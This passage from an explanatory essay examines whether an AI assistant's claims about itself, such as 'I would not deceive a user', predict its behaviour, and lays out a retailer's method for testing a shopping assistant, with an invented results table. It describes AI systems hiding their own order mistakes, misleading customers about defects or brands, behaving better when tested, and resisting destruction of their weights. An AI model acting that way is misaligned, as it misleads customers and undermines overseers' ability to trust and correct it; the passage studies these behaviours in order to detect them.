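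(0.10 × 0.97) / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.8%

so the denial has told us almost nothing. After an admission, the probability is 25%. If training got 60% of the deceptive models to admit it, a denial would lower the probability to about 4%. Training models to admit misbehavior could thus make their denials more informative as well.

### Stating a value as a resolution

When a person says "I would not deceive you", they may be making a commitment rather than a prediction. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often say what they believe or intend without examining their own minds. When someone is asked whether they will repay a loan, they consider whether to repay it, and "I will" expresses their decision. Moran calls such a statement an avowal. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. The gambler's record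 gives him good reason to expect a relapse, but if he only tries to predict whether he will gamble, he has already given up his resolution.

A resolution has to last long enough to influence what someone does, but a chat model's statement normally lasts only as long as it stays in the context window. It can still have an effect within a conversation. Gu and colleagues observe that models tend to stay consistent with preferences they have already stated, and therefore recommend starting a new chat for each question. Gemma similarly tends to keep an answer when that answer is visible.

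It is less clear that a model will follow its stated values when they are included in its prompt. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the instructions it reads before a conversation, and gave it the dilemmas again. A few models' choices moved closer to their stated values, but many moved further away, including those of every Claude model. Earlier work they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, so a ranking of 16 may be too much to apply at once.

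A ranking in the system prompt doesn't quite test avowal, because it is an instruction from someone else. A better test would compare how often a model deceives users after promising not to, after a user has only asked it not to, and when nobody has mentioned deception. If the promise reduced deception more than the request did, the model's statement would work somewhat like a resolution.

Training can make a self-description last beyond one conversation. In the experiments on self-concept described earlier, models that had learned to identify with their weights were more likely to reject operations that would destroy those weights. So learning to describe itself in a certain way can change how a model behaves. But those descriptions took effect through training, and an assistant isn't being trained when it tells a customer that it values honesty.

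### Checking "I would not deceive a user"

Suppose the shopping assistant makes this claim and a retailer wants to know whether to believe it. "Deceive" is too vague to test, so the retailer should first list situations and decide what would count as deception in each. For example, the store might instruct the assistant to promote the store's own brand, and a customer might ask whether that brand is the best value.

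For each situation, the retailer asks the assistant how often it would deceive the customer, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The retailer should ask each question in several phrasings and in a new conversation, and let the assistant answer "it depends". It also helps to ask which of two situations would more likely lead it to deceive. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, answers to such comparisons correlated with behavior at 0.22, far better than direct estimates of how often a model would do something.

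The retailer then has to measure what the assistant does in situations as close as possible to real ones. Blandfort and Pawar also generated new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations, and a model's behavior in these correlated only 0.14 with its behavior in the original ones. A model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested.

A model that shows no deception in a test may still deceive sometimes. If its true rate of deception is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 100 trials, this chance falls below 5% only when *r* is above about 3%, so a test that finds no deception is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in every 100 conversations.

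Finally, the retailer compares these figures with the measured behavior of a similar model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Assistant about itself | Assistant about AI agents in general | Similar model, measured | Assistant, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks about a known defect | 0% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Store promotes its own brand | 0% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
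| Assistant has made a mistake with an order | 0% | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Customer asks whether a discount is genuine | 0% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Average error | 15 points | 8.5 points | 7 points | |

The assistant's claim about itself is the worst predictor, and the similar model's record is the best. The third row is the most revealing, because this assistant hides its own mistakes far more often than the similar model does, and no one could have predicted that from general knowledge of assistants. If the assistant had said 25% for that row and kept its other estimates low, the retailer would have some evidence that the assistant knew something specific to itself.

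A developer with access to the model's activations can also check whether the same internal parts drive both the deception and the model's answers about it, as Atkinson and colleagues did for trained preferences. The developer could look for a direction in the activations that makes the assistant more likely to hide a mistake, then strengthen it in a separate conversation while asking the assistant how often it would hide one. If its estimate for itself rises while its estimates for other AI systems stay about the same, the developer has some reason to take its answers seriously in untested situations.
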